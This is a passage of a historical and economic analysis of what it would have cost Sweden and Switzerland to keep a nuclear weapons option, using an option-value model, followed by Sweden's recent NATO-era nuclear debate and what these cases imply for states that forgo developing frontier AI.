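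France and Britain wanted to threaten Soviet cities, whereas most Swedish planners wanted to stop an invasion, so Sweden could have accepted a smaller and more vulnerable force. The French total is therefore better treated as a warning of how far a programme's costs might grow than as a correction to the Swedish estimate. But the Soviet Union would have had a strong reason to destroy Swedish nuclear bombers on the ground, and Sweden's obvious response would have been to buy missiles or better-protected bases.

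Even for France, estimates of the total differ. Smith attributed about 12,500 million francs of French nuclear spending up to the end of 1964 to military purposes, nearly twice the 6,500 million labelled "the atom" in the defence budget. The rest was in the budgets of the civilian atomic energy commission and other agencies. His figure was about $2,550 million at the official exchange rate, while a French study for the United Nations put the cost of the warhead programme over the same period at $1,880 million. The difference may come partly from submarine propulsion and similar work, and partly from how each study divided shared costs.

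Sweden would have had the same difficulty if it had used Marviken for weapons. The armed forces could have made their programme look cheap by paying only for the extra fuel and leaving the cost of the reactor in AE's accounts.

Total nuclear spending is a poor guide to how close a country was to a bomb. By the end of 1964 Sweden had spent about $310 million on nuclear work of all kinds, according to Smith. That was well over the consultants' estimate of the cost of a hundred warheads, but most of it had paid for other things, and Sweden still had no plant for extracting weapons plutonium. West Germany had spent $850 million without a weapons programme. India had spent only $220 million, yet it had all the facilities it needed to produce material for a small arsenal.

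### Plutonium or enriched uranium

Magnusson estimated in 1955 that a gas diffusion plant for five devices a year would cost only 17 per cent more to build than a plutonium programme of the same size. Later evidence suggests he badly underestimated the cost of diffusion. The United Nations consultants put a plutonium complex for ten warheads a year at $77 million and a diffusion plant of economic size at $750 million to $1,000 million. The official estimate for the smaller plant at Pierrelatte was $1,028 million. Sweden therefore had even more reason to prefer plutonium than Magnusson's estimate suggested.

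The same evidence counts against the Swiss estimate that uranium would cost about a third as much as plutonium. If the Swiss were counting on centrifuges, the consultants' figures suggest that the uranium would have cost more than plutonium. Working from the published design of an early centrifuge, the consultants estimated that a plant producing 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would cost $130 million to build and $13 million a year to run. At 25 kilograms per warhead, it could supply two warheads a year, and the uranium for each would cost $12.5 million. Plutonium would cost about $7 million per warhead from a plant supplying one a year, and about $1.5 million from a plant supplying ten.

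Governments had classified most centrifuge research, so the Swiss may have expected a much better machine than the published one. But without such a machine, the estimate of 720 million francs was probably far too low.

The plutonium estimate of 2,100 million francs, by contrast, looks high. It equalled about 1.3 years of planned Swiss military spending, while the consultants' hundred plutonium warheads would have cost 0.5 to 0.6 of a year's spending. Part of the gap arises because the Swiss were planning for 27 years rather than the consultants' ten.

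### What the planners left out

No surviving estimate covers everything that a usable nuclear force would have needed.

| Cost | Swedish estimates | Swiss estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and missiles | Left out in 1953 and 1955, included from 1962 | Left out in 1963 |
| Testing | Explicitly included in 1965 | No test site available in 1963 |
| Warning, command and surviving a first strike | No separate figure known | No separate figure known |
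| Cuts to conventional forces | Avoided in 1962 by assuming a larger budget | Acknowledged in 1963 but not priced |
| Foreign reactions | "Some unwanted risk", not priced | Ministers disagreed, no price |

The United Nations report indicates what protection might have cost. For a force of 30 to 50 bombers, the consultants allowed $120 million for the aircraft and related equipment, and $60 million for dispersed bases, fighters, anti-aircraft defences and simple ways of getting past enemy defences. Protection also accounted for $10 million of the $25 million annual running cost. Over ten years, protection came to more than a third of the total cost. Switzerland already kept aircraft in mountain caverns, so it had paid for some of this protection.

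Planners may also have underestimated the staff they would need. Magnusson thought in 1955 that making five plutonium devices a year would take 800 to 900 people. The consultants cited a study that found continuous warhead production would need 1,300 engineers and 500 scientists, but they did not say how many warheads that staff would produce. Producing 50 missiles might take 19,000 people at the peak, more than seven times the number developing Sweden's Viggen aircraft in 1966.

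Uranium free of inspection would have added less to the cost than its political importance might suggest. The Swedish study for the United Nations assumed that a country could buy uranium on the open market, and left out investment in mines. Fuel for the weapons-only reactor making 80 kilograms of plutonium a year cost $2.5 million annually. If that entire sum had been for uranium, and Swedish uranium had cost 70 per cent more, the extra expense over ten years would have been $17.5 million, less than a tenth of the $188 million for a hundred warheads.

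The cost of foreign reactions is much harder to estimate. The consultants warned that a neighbour might respond by building its own bomb or launching a preventive attack, and that nuclear weapons could make their owner a direct target. They also pointed out that no nuclear power had managed without conventional forces. A small state would therefore have had to pay for both, while possibly facing a greater threat.

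### Applying the Mirage overrun

The Mirage affair gives a rough way to correct the Swiss uranium estimate. The table applies the aircraft's cost overrun, measured against the 827.9 million francs approved in 1961, to the 720 million francs estimated for uranium.

| Overrun applied | Increase | Uranium programme (million francs) | Per bomb (million francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's request, without inflation | 43% | 1,030 | 20.6 |
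| Government's full request | 70% | 1,221 | 24.4 |
| Inquiry's lower figure | 81% | 1,305 | 26.1 |
| Inquiry's upper figure | 105% | 1,478 | 29.6 |

Even the highest of these totals would have averaged only 42 million francs a year over 35 years, or 2.6 per cent of planned military spending, and would have been well below the Swiss estimate for plutonium. The choice of material therefore affected the cost more than an overrun as bad as the Mirage's would have.

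The calculation is only an illustration, because one aircraft purchase cannot show how wrong a nuclear estimate was likely to be. The uranium programme's overrun could easily have been larger, since the Mirage began as an existing design whereas the programme probably depended on centrifuges. Forecasts can also be too high. According to Smith, American analysts expected early in 1963 that the French nuclear programme would need 7,000 million francs in 1965, but two years later they had lowered that forecast to about 5,900 million.

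### Whether better figures would have mattered

Most of the corrections would have raised the estimated costs, which would have strengthened the case for giving up nuclear weapons, as Sweden and Switzerland eventually did. Erlander would probably have opposed the bomb even if the estimates had been lower, because he objected to it on security grounds.

More accurate estimates might have changed when Sweden gave up the programme. If the armed forces had expected to spend 8 or 22 per cent of their budget on the weapons, instead of 5 per cent or less, the army and navy would have had good reason to oppose the programme before 1965. In an opinion piece in *The Spectator*, Wennstrom lists the military's concerns about cost among the reasons Sweden shelved its plans. Jonter does not include cost among his main reasons, but both accounts can be right if cost mattered more to officers than to Erlander.

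A more candid estimate in 1963 would have shown Swiss ministers how much depended on centrifuges, and they might then have refused further work before the Mirage affair. It seems less likely that a more reliable estimate could have persuaded them to approve the work, since in 1964 they refused to pay for the research that might have produced one.

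## What each state gave up and what it received

When they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Sweden and Switzerland gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, which neither yet had. They kept a weaker form of that right, because Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A Swedish government that withdrew in the 1970s could still have built a bomb, but it would have started without a reprocessing plant and with foreign governments already alarmed.

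### What the right to build was worth

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory for such choices in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat a company's opportunity to invest as an option. If the investment is hard to undo, the future is uncertain and the company can wait, an expected return just above the cost is not enough to justify investing, because the company would lose the chance to learn more first.

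A very simple version is enough for a state that may or may not want nuclear weapons later. Let p be the chance that it will want them, V what they would then be worth, K the cost of building them, D the harm from other countries' reactions, and c the carrying cost of the option. All the sums are present values, which means that future amounts count for less than the same amounts today. Keeping the option pays only if

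p × max(V − K − D, 0) > c

"Max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. If a state finds that the weapons are not worth building, it can choose not to build them, so it never loses more than c.

The Swedish figures of 1965 supply two of the five numbers. Commanders considered preparations costing 50 million kronor (c), and planners estimated that a hundred weapons would cost 1,950 million (K). The Swedish air force magazine FV-nytt (1965) gave the defence budget for 1965/66 as 4,152 million kronor, so the preparations would have taken 1.2 per cent of one year's spending. Nobody estimated V, the weapons' worth to Sweden in a crisis, or D, the cost of foreign reactions. If, for illustration, V were 3,500 million kronor and D were 550 million, subtracting K and D from V would leave a net worth of 1,000 million. The preparations would then break even if the chance of wanting the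 weapons were 50 divided by 1,000, or 5 per cent.

| Assumed net worth, V − K − D (million kronor) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| 250 | 20% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% |

Because the net worth is a difference between large numbers, it is very sensitive to errors in K, the cost of the weapons. If the weapons cost 20 per cent more than planned, the net worth falls from 1,000 million to 610 million and the break-even chance rises to 8 per cent. If they cost 50 per cent more, which is a smaller overrun than the Mirage programme's, the net worth falls to 25 million, and preparations costing 50 million are not worth making even if Sweden is certain to want the weapons.

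The example also overstates the value of the preparations, because Sweden could have built weapons without them. The 50 million kronor would only have shortened the wait. If having the weapons a couple of years sooner accounted for a quarter of the weapons' net worth, the preparations were worth 250 million in a crisis, and the break-even chance was 20 per cent. Keeping the option usable might also have cost more than 50 million. FOA applied for 6 million kronor. If it had received that amount every year for ten years, on top of the 50 million, the extra spending would have had a present value of about 49 million at 4 per cent interest, which would roughly double every percentage in the table.

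To illustrate Dixit and Pindyck's argument for waiting, suppose that V will turn out to be either 1,000 million or 5,000 million kronor, with equal chances, while K and D together stay at 2,500 million. A government that builds at once can expect a gain of 500 million, since the average V is 3,000 million. A government that waits until it knows V builds only if V is 5,000 million. It then has an even chance of gaining 2,500 million, so its expected gain is 1,250 million. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 750 million. In Sweden, two years of waiting had delayed the earliest possible weapon by only about six months. The same reasoning counts against giving up the option early, because a state that renounces for good can no longer use what it learns.

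### How the numbers moved in the 1960s

| | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of wanting the weapons | Probably fell as fear of a Soviet attack eased | Unclear while West Germany's intentions were unknown; fell once it signed the treaty |
| V, their worth | Fell as officers expected fewer uses for them and came to assume American help | Disputed between officers and ministers |
| K, cost of building | 1,812–1,988 million kronor for the Marviken programmes (1962), 2,200 million (1963), 1,950 million (1965) | 720 million francs, probably for 50 bombs (1963); 1,500–2,625 million for 400 (1968) |
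| D, harm from reactions | Rose with dependence on American fuel and missiles | Rose as the treaty took shape |
| c, carrying cost | Rose when the civilian programme stopped serving military needs | 20 million francs requested in 1964; the government paid for one specialist |

K hardly changed in Sweden, which is another reason to doubt that cost drove the decision. The carrying cost changed much more. Once Marviken was to run on enriched fuel, the armed forces had to ask for money of their own, and each request gave opponents of the bomb something to vote against. Jonter similarly concludes from the Swedish case that building nuclear weapons takes a long time even for a country with a nuclear industry, and that the more open the country is, the more chance opponents of the weapons have to organise.

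The change in D alone could have been decisive. If D, the harm from other countries' reactions, exceeds V minus K, which is 1,550 million kronor in the example, the weapons are not worth building even in a crisis. The left side of the formula is then zero, and any carrying cost is too high. Erlander's view in 1961 that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable amounts to a judgement that D was this large. It explains how his government could refuse 6 million kronor for research when the defence budget was more than 4,000 million.

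Switzerland shows that a state can also reduce c, the cost of keeping the nuclear option open, by letting the option decay. Employing a single specialist cost almost nothing, but he could not both search for uranium and settle the centrifuge question. The government saved money but accepted a longer wait and a less certain price if it ever wanted to build a weapon.

### When the option does harm

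A financial option is never worth less than nothing, because its owner can let it lapse. That holds only if nobody behaves differently because the owner has it. A nuclear option may frighten a neighbour into starting its own programme, lead an enemy to aim missiles at research sites, or make a supplier hold back technology. These losses come whether or not the state ever builds. If h stands for them, the value of the option is

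p × max(V − K − D, 0) − c − h

Suppose the weapons have a net worth of 1,000 million kronor, the chance that Sweden will want them is 10 per cent, and preparations cost 50 million. The option is then worth 50 million before subtracting h, the cost of holding it in lost trade, lost cooperation or extra danger. If h is more than 50 million, Sweden would be better off without the option. If h is more than 100 million, that would be true even if the preparations were free.

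There is some evidence that h was real. In July 1958 a Swiss declaration in principle was enough for Mikoyan to pronounce Swiss neutrality dead, and in 1963 Sweden's choice of reactor led Seaborg to ask whether the country was planning a bomb. But the harm seems to have been modest. Washington agreed to sell Sweden missiles in 1960, while Swedish ministers were openly defending freedom of action. Erlander's remark to Undén was about acquiring weapons, so it belongs under D. h can also be negative, since other governments may treat a country more carefully if they think it could build a bomb.

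### What a promise could achieve

Suppose that Sweden's renunciation made other countries less likely to arm, and that this lowered by two and a half percentage points the chance of an event that would cost Sweden 2,000 million kronor. The renunciation would then be worth 50 million kronor, as much as the option in the last example, so Sweden would lose nothing overall by giving the option up.

Renouncing the bomb can influence other governments only if they know about the decision and believe it will last. Erlander's change of mind in 1961 met neither condition. The National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?* (2016) describes how he privately decided against the bomb but kept putting off Rapp's requests for money without openly ruling it out. For about seven years, foreign governments therefore still had to allow for a Swedish bomb, even though Sweden's leader did not want one.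 He had good domestic reasons for this, but he gave up whatever a public promise might have achieved abroad. The treaty met both conditions, because inspectors could check the promise and leaving required a public announcement.

Each country's promise on its own probably changed few minds. Erlander had argued in 1956 that a Swedish bomb would encourage imitators, and American officials feared the same. But no document cited by Jonter or Stussi-Lauterburg shows a third country giving up its programme because Sweden or Switzerland had. West Germany signed the treaty one day after Switzerland, but it had much larger reasons to sign. A treaty makes the calculation easier for a small state, because each member gives up its own option and gets the restraint of all the others in return. Swiss officers feared a German bomb above all, so Switzerland probably gained more from West Germany's signature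 than it could have from centrifuge research.

Sweden also gained credibility in pressing the nuclear powers to disarm, because it had stopped preparing to build a bomb itself. Alva Myrdal, who had led this diplomacy, received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982. It is hard to say how much this credibility helped a country that still had to defend itself.

### A weapon without a market price

All these examples use invented values for V, and a sceptic could fairly object that the formula's results are still guesses. An oil company can value an undeveloped field from the price of oil, but protection against invasion has no market price, and even the device group never put a figure on it. Its value would also have depended on events for which there are no useful statistics, such as whether a Soviet commander would call off a landing because Sweden had a few dozen small bombs.

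The objection rules out only one of Dixit and Pindyck's two methods of valuing an option, the one that relies on traded assets. The other uses the decision-maker's own probabilities and values, so it cannot produce an objective price, but it can show whether someone's beliefs are consistent. An officer who wanted the 50 million kronor for preparations and thought the weapons had a net worth of 500 million had to believe there was at least a 10 per cent chance that Sweden would want them. If he would not defend that figure, he had no financial case for the preparations.

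V sometimes has an upper limit too. If extra aircraft, mines and tanks could stop an invasion equally well, nuclear weapons were worth no more than those forces would cost. This comparison works for battlefield weapons, but less well for deterring a nuclear attack, because no number of tanks can do that.

Erlander's government refused to spend 6 million kronor on the research FOA wanted in 1966, which shows that it did not think the whole package was worth the money and the trouble. The refusal does not show how much either counted. If the research would have been worth 1,000 million kronor to Sweden in a crisis, the government acted as if the chance of that crisis was below 0.6 per cent. But it may have believed that the research would be worth much less, or that allowing it would split the party.

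### Did anyone pay Sweden?

Calling a benefit a reward for renunciation requires evidence that the giver offered it in return for restraint and would otherwise have withheld it. Pressure is a threat to take away something a state already has or can expect. A state may also receive benefits for reasons unrelated to its restraint. The difference between reward and pressure depends on what would normally have happened. If the United States normally sold missiles to friendly countries, stopping the sales to Sweden would have been a punishment; otherwise, the sales were a favour for which it might have wanted something in return.

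| What Sweden got | Known condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap enriched uranium | No weapons use, with inspection | Payment for accepting limits on the fuel, offered to other buyers too |
| American missiles | None tied to the bomb in the 1960 policy paper | Possible pressure, since Sweden could lose them |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation | Peaceful use | Partly payment, partly pressure |
| Presumed American protection | None known | Would probably have come anyway |

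Cheap American uranium was the closest thing to a payment, but it did not secure a promise that Sweden would never have a bomb. A buyer could in principle use American uranium in its power stations and build a separate military reactor fuelled from its own mines, which is roughly what Swedish planners proposed in 1965. The discount therefore only made it unattractive to use one reactor for both power and weapons.

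The missiles are a better example of pressure, since Jonter thinks they gave Washington leverage. Sweden already had permission to buy and make them when its government refused further nuclear preparations. Fear of losing them could have influenced that decision, but they cannot have been a reward that followed it.

An American promise of protection would have been worth far more to Sweden than fuel or missiles, but historians and analysts disagree on whether Sweden received one. OSW's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), an analysis from a research institute in Warsaw, says that Sweden secretly received American security assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear guarantees. Jonter, who studied the Swedish archives, found no evidence that the United States had even told Sweden it intended to help. Jonter is the safer source here, because OSW makes its claim in one sentence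 of background to a piece on current politics and cites no source. Even if the assurances were proven, they would count as something Sweden got in exchange only if the United States had made them conditional on Sweden giving up the bomb. The United States had its own reasons to keep the Soviet Union out of Scandinavia, and those would have applied, though perhaps less strongly, to a Sweden with nuclear weapons.

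Sweden's largest measurable gain was a saving in its own budget. By the planners' figures, it avoided spending 1,950 million kronor, almost half of its defence spending in 1965/66.

"Unnegotiated" therefore fits the Swedish evidence better than "unpaid", which is too strong. American policy made restraint more attractive and a bomb less so, but no known document shows Sweden asking for anything in return for giving up its nuclear option, or anyone offering it something to do so.

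### The Swiss case and the treaty's terms

Switzerland received even less that one could link to its restraint. Celio wanted something in return for signing, but Spühler proposed signing without it. Switzerland bought its Mirages from France, so the United States had no comparable control over its main combat aircraft. It would have had the advantage of NATO members on three sides with or without a bomb.

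Both countries accepted a bargain in the treaty. Article IV recognises members' right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises cooperation on it, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. These were real terms, and Sweden helped negotiate them in Geneva. But they were the same for every member without nuclear weapons, whether it had spent twenty years studying the bomb or had never considered one. They also came too late to explain why Switzerland cut its project to one specialist in 1964 or why Sweden refused new research in 1966.

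Other countries have received something in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Under agreements reached in 1994, Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and received reactor fuel from Russia and written security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Ukraine had existing weapons that the other governments badly wanted removed, whereas Sweden and Switzerland had studies, laboratories and a few tonnes of uranium, and their own governments were already losing interest in building a bomb.

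### Who gives up for nothing

If the option to build nuclear weapons is worth −40, −10, 20, 80 and 300 million to five states, after all costs, the first two will give it up without payment. The other three will want at least what it is worth to them. A researcher who studies only the states that gave it up for nothing will conclude that restraint is free, although the option is worth 70 million on average across the five.

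Sweden and Switzerland may be like the first two states. By the time each signed the treaty, its leaders doubted that nuclear weapons would help, so it is largely unsurprising that neither received compensation. That is weak evidence of what a government that still wanted the bomb would have asked for. India, for example, already had plants able to produce bomb material in the mid-1960s, and it refused to sign the treaty.

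The problem is limited, because Sweden and Switzerland valued the option of a bomb highly compared with most countries, which never studied one in any detail. They also valued it more in 1958 than in 1968. A Swedish government might well have demanded a lot in return for giving it up in 1958, when the public was almost evenly divided, the Conservatives wanted tactical weapons and the Supreme Commander was pressing for them. The two cases are therefore better evidence that a state's demands can shrink over a decade than that these states would never have demanded anything.

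### Theories of nuclear reversal

The political scientist Ariel Levite argued in *Never Say Never Again* (2003) that states rarely give up nuclear weapons in a single, clear decision. Many stop a programme but keep some ability to resume it. He called this "nuclear hedging" and defined it as keeping, or seeming to keep, an ability to make weapons from a country's own resources within weeks to a few years. On that definition Sweden's hedge was weak in 1965, when planners expected to wait five and a half years for production to start. Hughes reported a claim that the preparations they wanted would have cut the wait to three or four years, so the argument of 1965–66 was in effect about whether Sweden should fully meet that definition. For almost twenty years Switzerland's working committee wanted to hedge, but it cost about 22,650 francs a year in its early years and could do little more than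 update the paperwork.

Levite's idea helps describe what the two countries kept, while Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer an explanation of why states stop in *Nuclear Politics* (2017). In their theory, a state gets the bomb only if it has both a motive and an opportunity. It has a motive if it faces a serious threat and no ally reliably protects it. It has an opportunity if it is strong enough to deter a preventive attack or has an ally that will shield the programme. In the terms used above, a protected state has a low V, and a weak state without an ally has a high D.

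This fits the Swedish evidence quite well. In the 1950s Sweden had a motive, because it faced a powerful adversary without a formal ally, but it could not easily have protected a weapons plant from the Soviet Union. Its officers later came to believe in American protection, which weakened their motive too. The theory explains the timing less well. Sweden was as weak beside the Soviet Union in 1954, when Swedlund called for the bomb, as it was in 1961, when Erlander rejected it. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Swiss officers wanted hundreds of warheads while ministers would pay for only one specialist, since both groups faced the same neighbours.

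Maria Rost Rublee argues in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), which includes Sweden among its cases, that the growing international rejection of nuclear weapons changed what leaders thought a responsible and secure country should do. According to Jonter, Erlander and Undén did decide to work for international disarmament instead of adapting Swedish defence to each new weapon. In 1969, Swedish officials also told the Swiss that signing the treaty was a duty for neutral states. Supporters of a security explanation can answer that Sweden began turning away from nuclear weapons before the treaty existed, and that Swedish diplomats helped create the norm that supposedly persuaded them. Rublee's account explains the final step, from quietly dropping the weapons to promising never to acquire them, more convincingly than it explains Erlander's first doubts in 1957.

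Both theories are useful here mainly because they explain how a state could give up nuclear weapons without receiving anything in return. It may stop because it has no safe way to build them, or because its leaders no longer want them. The first kind of restraint may end if a new ally offers protection, and the second if a new threat changes the leaders' minds.

### Sweden inside NATO

Sweden's decision to seek NATO membership is now testing how lasting its nuclear restraint is. It applied after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, dropping the neutrality that had shaped all the earlier estimates. *Nordic Nukes*, from the American research institute CSIS, describes a rapid internal review between February and May 2022 that left little time for public debate about the nuclear side of membership. Sweden set no preconditions for joining, but Ulf Kristersson, then leader of the opposition,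 said he would support the Danish and Norwegian practice of keeping nuclear weapons out of the country in peacetime.

Sweden joined NATO in 2024, which gave it the treaty-based American nuclear protection it lacked in the 1960s. It also joined NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which shapes the alliance's deterrence policy. According to OSW, Swedish Gripen fighters took part for the first time in October 2025 in exercises in which conventional aircraft escort and protect nuclear bombers.

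That month the head of the armed forces, Michael Claesson, denied rumours of a new Swedish nuclear weapons programme. He said there was "no plan to restart that right now" and that NATO's deterrent left no need for any other arrangement (Allen, 2025, *Sweden’s Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). By early February 2026 he was suggesting that Europe should consider developing its own nuclear deterrence so that it would depend less on the United States.

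The debate had grown in the meantime. On 10 January the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* published an article arguing that Sweden should lead a discussion of nuclear deterrence in northern Europe. The article questioned whether American policy was predictable and raised concerns about who might govern France and Britain in future. Later that month Kristersson, by now prime minister, revealed talks with both countries about nuclear cooperation. Breaking Defense's *Sweden weighs Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026) reported that the talks were at a very early stage, with no concrete proposals. In late February the defence minister, Pål Jonson, said Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime.

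The public has moved much less. In Novus polls cited by OSW, 68 per cent of Swedes opposed Swedish nuclear weapons and 17 per cent supported them, compared with 69 and 17 per cent in 1965. Opinion is more divided on stationing American nuclear weapons in Sweden, which 55 per cent opposed and 41 per cent supported in January 2026.

In some respects, a Swedish programme would also start from a weaker position than in 1965. OSW points out that Sweden still has three nuclear power plants and a fuel factory at Västerås, but it lacks key parts of the fuel cycle, and the factory does not enrich uranium. Sweden would also have to leave or break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The *Dagens Nyheter* article in effect argued that p had risen, but K and D are probably higher too.

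The government has chosen to work with France instead. On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France holds nuclear talks and exercises with European partners. The two countries' nuclear steering group first met in Paris on 23 April, according to *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group* (Swedish Prime Minister's Office, 2026). French officials expected the subject to come up when Macron and Kristersson met for the signing of a warship deal, as KLKN-TV's *France to supply Sweden with 4 frigates* reported. As with the American missiles around 1960, arms sales and nuclear policy are developing at the same time, but no published condition links them.

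In August, Russia's ambassador in Stockholm, Sergey Belyaev, said that Russia would take into account the possibility of nuclear weapons in Sweden, according to *Russia to Factor Possible Nuclear Weapons on Swedish Soil* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His statement is poor evidence of what Russian planners will do, because he had an obvious interest in discouraging the Swedes. But it clearly shows a government responding to an option before anyone has used it.

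As Regeringskansliet's *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (2026) announced, Swedish Gripens joined Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise, which began on 13 October. From 16 to 18 November they flew over northern Sweden with Rafale fighters from the French Strategic Air Forces. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* calls the November exercise the first that Sweden and France held together under the policy, and says it did not involve nuclear weapons. Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces* (2026) counts ten countries, including Sweden, that now work with France in this way.

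The opposition parties won a narrow majority in the election of 13 September but could not agree on a government. On 4 December, Kristersson presented a new minority cabinet in which Jonson remained defence minister, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026).

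## What the two cases imply for states that forgo frontier AI

Sweden and Switzerland had never built nuclear weapons and hardly wanted them by the time they signed the treaty giving them up. Researchers now propose that states make a comparable promise about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, outlines an agreement that would delay AI far more capable than people until developers can build it safely.

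Such proposals often borrow from nuclear history. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares how states can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other arms and environmental agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the parallels other researchers have drawn. None of the works on AI discussed below appears to use the Swedish or Swiss cost studies, so the comparison with them is an inference from the history, not an established finding.

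### States with and without leading developers

According to figures collected in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Restraint would require their governments to hold back companies that already have staff, computers and paying customers. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. Most of the cost of entry is already spent, so these states would be giving up a working industry.

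Sweden and Switzerland offer little guidance there. Arms control between the superpowers is a closer parallel. One researcher discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy* argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, depending on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is.

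Other states would have to build an industry first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies deploy their models. Sweden and Switzerland host no frontier developer. A state in that position would give up the option to enter the industry later.

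Here, "forgoing" frontier AI means not developing it. A state that agrees not to train frontier models can still buy access to foreign ones, much as the 1968 treaty let Sweden keep its reactors. A promise not to use frontier AI at all would be a much larger sacrifice, and neither Sweden nor Switzerland ever gave up anything like that.

### The cost of entry

| What a newcomer would pay for | Estimate |
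|---|---|
| Training programme for one model at the 2026 frontier | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| One model at the frontier of late 2027 | $1–3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI processors | $3–5 billion |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | Almost $40 billion |
| A world-class European developer for three years | €30–35 billion |

The first four figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski. The last is from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wants Europe to pool money for a laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics research centre. Like the Swedish officers who called the bomb affordable, it wants the project to go ahead, so its figure may be too low.

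Quoting only the cost of a training run is as misleading as the Swedish estimates of 1955, which left out the aircraft. A developer also has to pay for the data centre, the power supply, failed experiments and researchers whom American companies want to hire.

Public programmes in Europe are much smaller. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (February 2026) announced a competition to fund one frontier model. The winner, a consortium called EUROPA led by the Italian company Domyn, plans an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (Digital Watch, *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*). It will get up to 2.5 per cent of the computing capacity of the EU's supercomputer network for a year (The AI Track, *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*). By comparison, Kimi K3, which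 the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but EUROPA's share of computing capacity suggests that it will not catch up with the leaders.

Sweden's plans are modest too. In 2024 the Swedish AI Commission's *Roadmap for Sweden* called for 12.5 billion kronor over five years, about $1.14 billion at the exchange rate in Ericsson's *AI Commission delivers urgent roadmap to Swedish Government* (2024). That is only 3 to 4 per cent of the think tank's estimate for a European developer. The proposal included about 1.8 billion kronor over ten years for high-performance computing (NAISS, *The AI Commission*, 2024). In February 2026 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation announced a national language model (*New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model*, 2026), but its developers will start from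 existing models (The Star, *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish*, 2026).

Switzerland has spent more than 100 million francs on its Alps supercomputer and a research initiative that produced an open model called Apertus, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland must not give in to the Big Tech narrative*. One view noted in a Swiss Science Council report (2026) is that Swiss natural resources are insufficient or too expensive for the largest kind of supercomputing. Neither Sweden nor Switzerland seems to have published an estimate for a national frontier AI developer that is comparable to the Swedish device group's 1962 report.

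Such an estimate would also go out of date much faster. The Swedish estimates for a hundred weapons changed little in the early 1960s, and a bomb built in 1965 would have been just as powerful in 1975. In AI, the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Better methods have meanwhile halved the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months.

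If both trends continue, a frontier model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched in two years for $12.5 million, even if computing became no cheaper. Training a model at the new frontier would cost about $1,225 million, almost a hundred times as much. Frontier costs may grow more slowly as developers run short of power and capital, but the gap would still widen. A government that needs only a fixed level of ability can therefore save money by waiting, but joining the leaders becomes more expensive every year.

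### Staff, computers and open models

To keep the option of entering later, a state needs people who can train large models and computers for them to practise on. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest tens of millions of dollars a year for testing models and training specialists. State-controlled computers that can run existing models for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions. For comparison, the Swiss Federal Audit Office puts the cost of the Swiss government's new cloud system at 319.4 million francs over eight years, or about 40 million a year, although it is for general government computing.

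These sums are tiny compared with the cost of entry, but far larger than what Switzerland once spent on its committee for nuclear questions. The money would also be useful immediately, since specialists who can judge whether a model is safe for hospitals are worth paying even if the state never trains its own model.

Civilian needs may divert the work, as they did at Marviken. A team that adapts foreign models to Swedish will learn a lot about the Swedish language but much less about training a frontier model from scratch. The government might think it was preserving the option of building one while the necessary skills disappeared.

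Open models change the calculation more than anything else. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

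A state that drops its AI programme can still download a good model for free, which makes a national developer less valuable and the lack of one less frightening. Sweden had no such fallback if it let its nuclear programme lapse, because no foreign laboratory was going to make a working bomb freely available four months after the Americans had built theirs.

However, a state that downloaded the best open model today and did not update it would be about sixteen months behind the frontier after a year. It would also have learned little about how to build a successor, because the weights do not show how the developer collected the data or recovered from failed runs.

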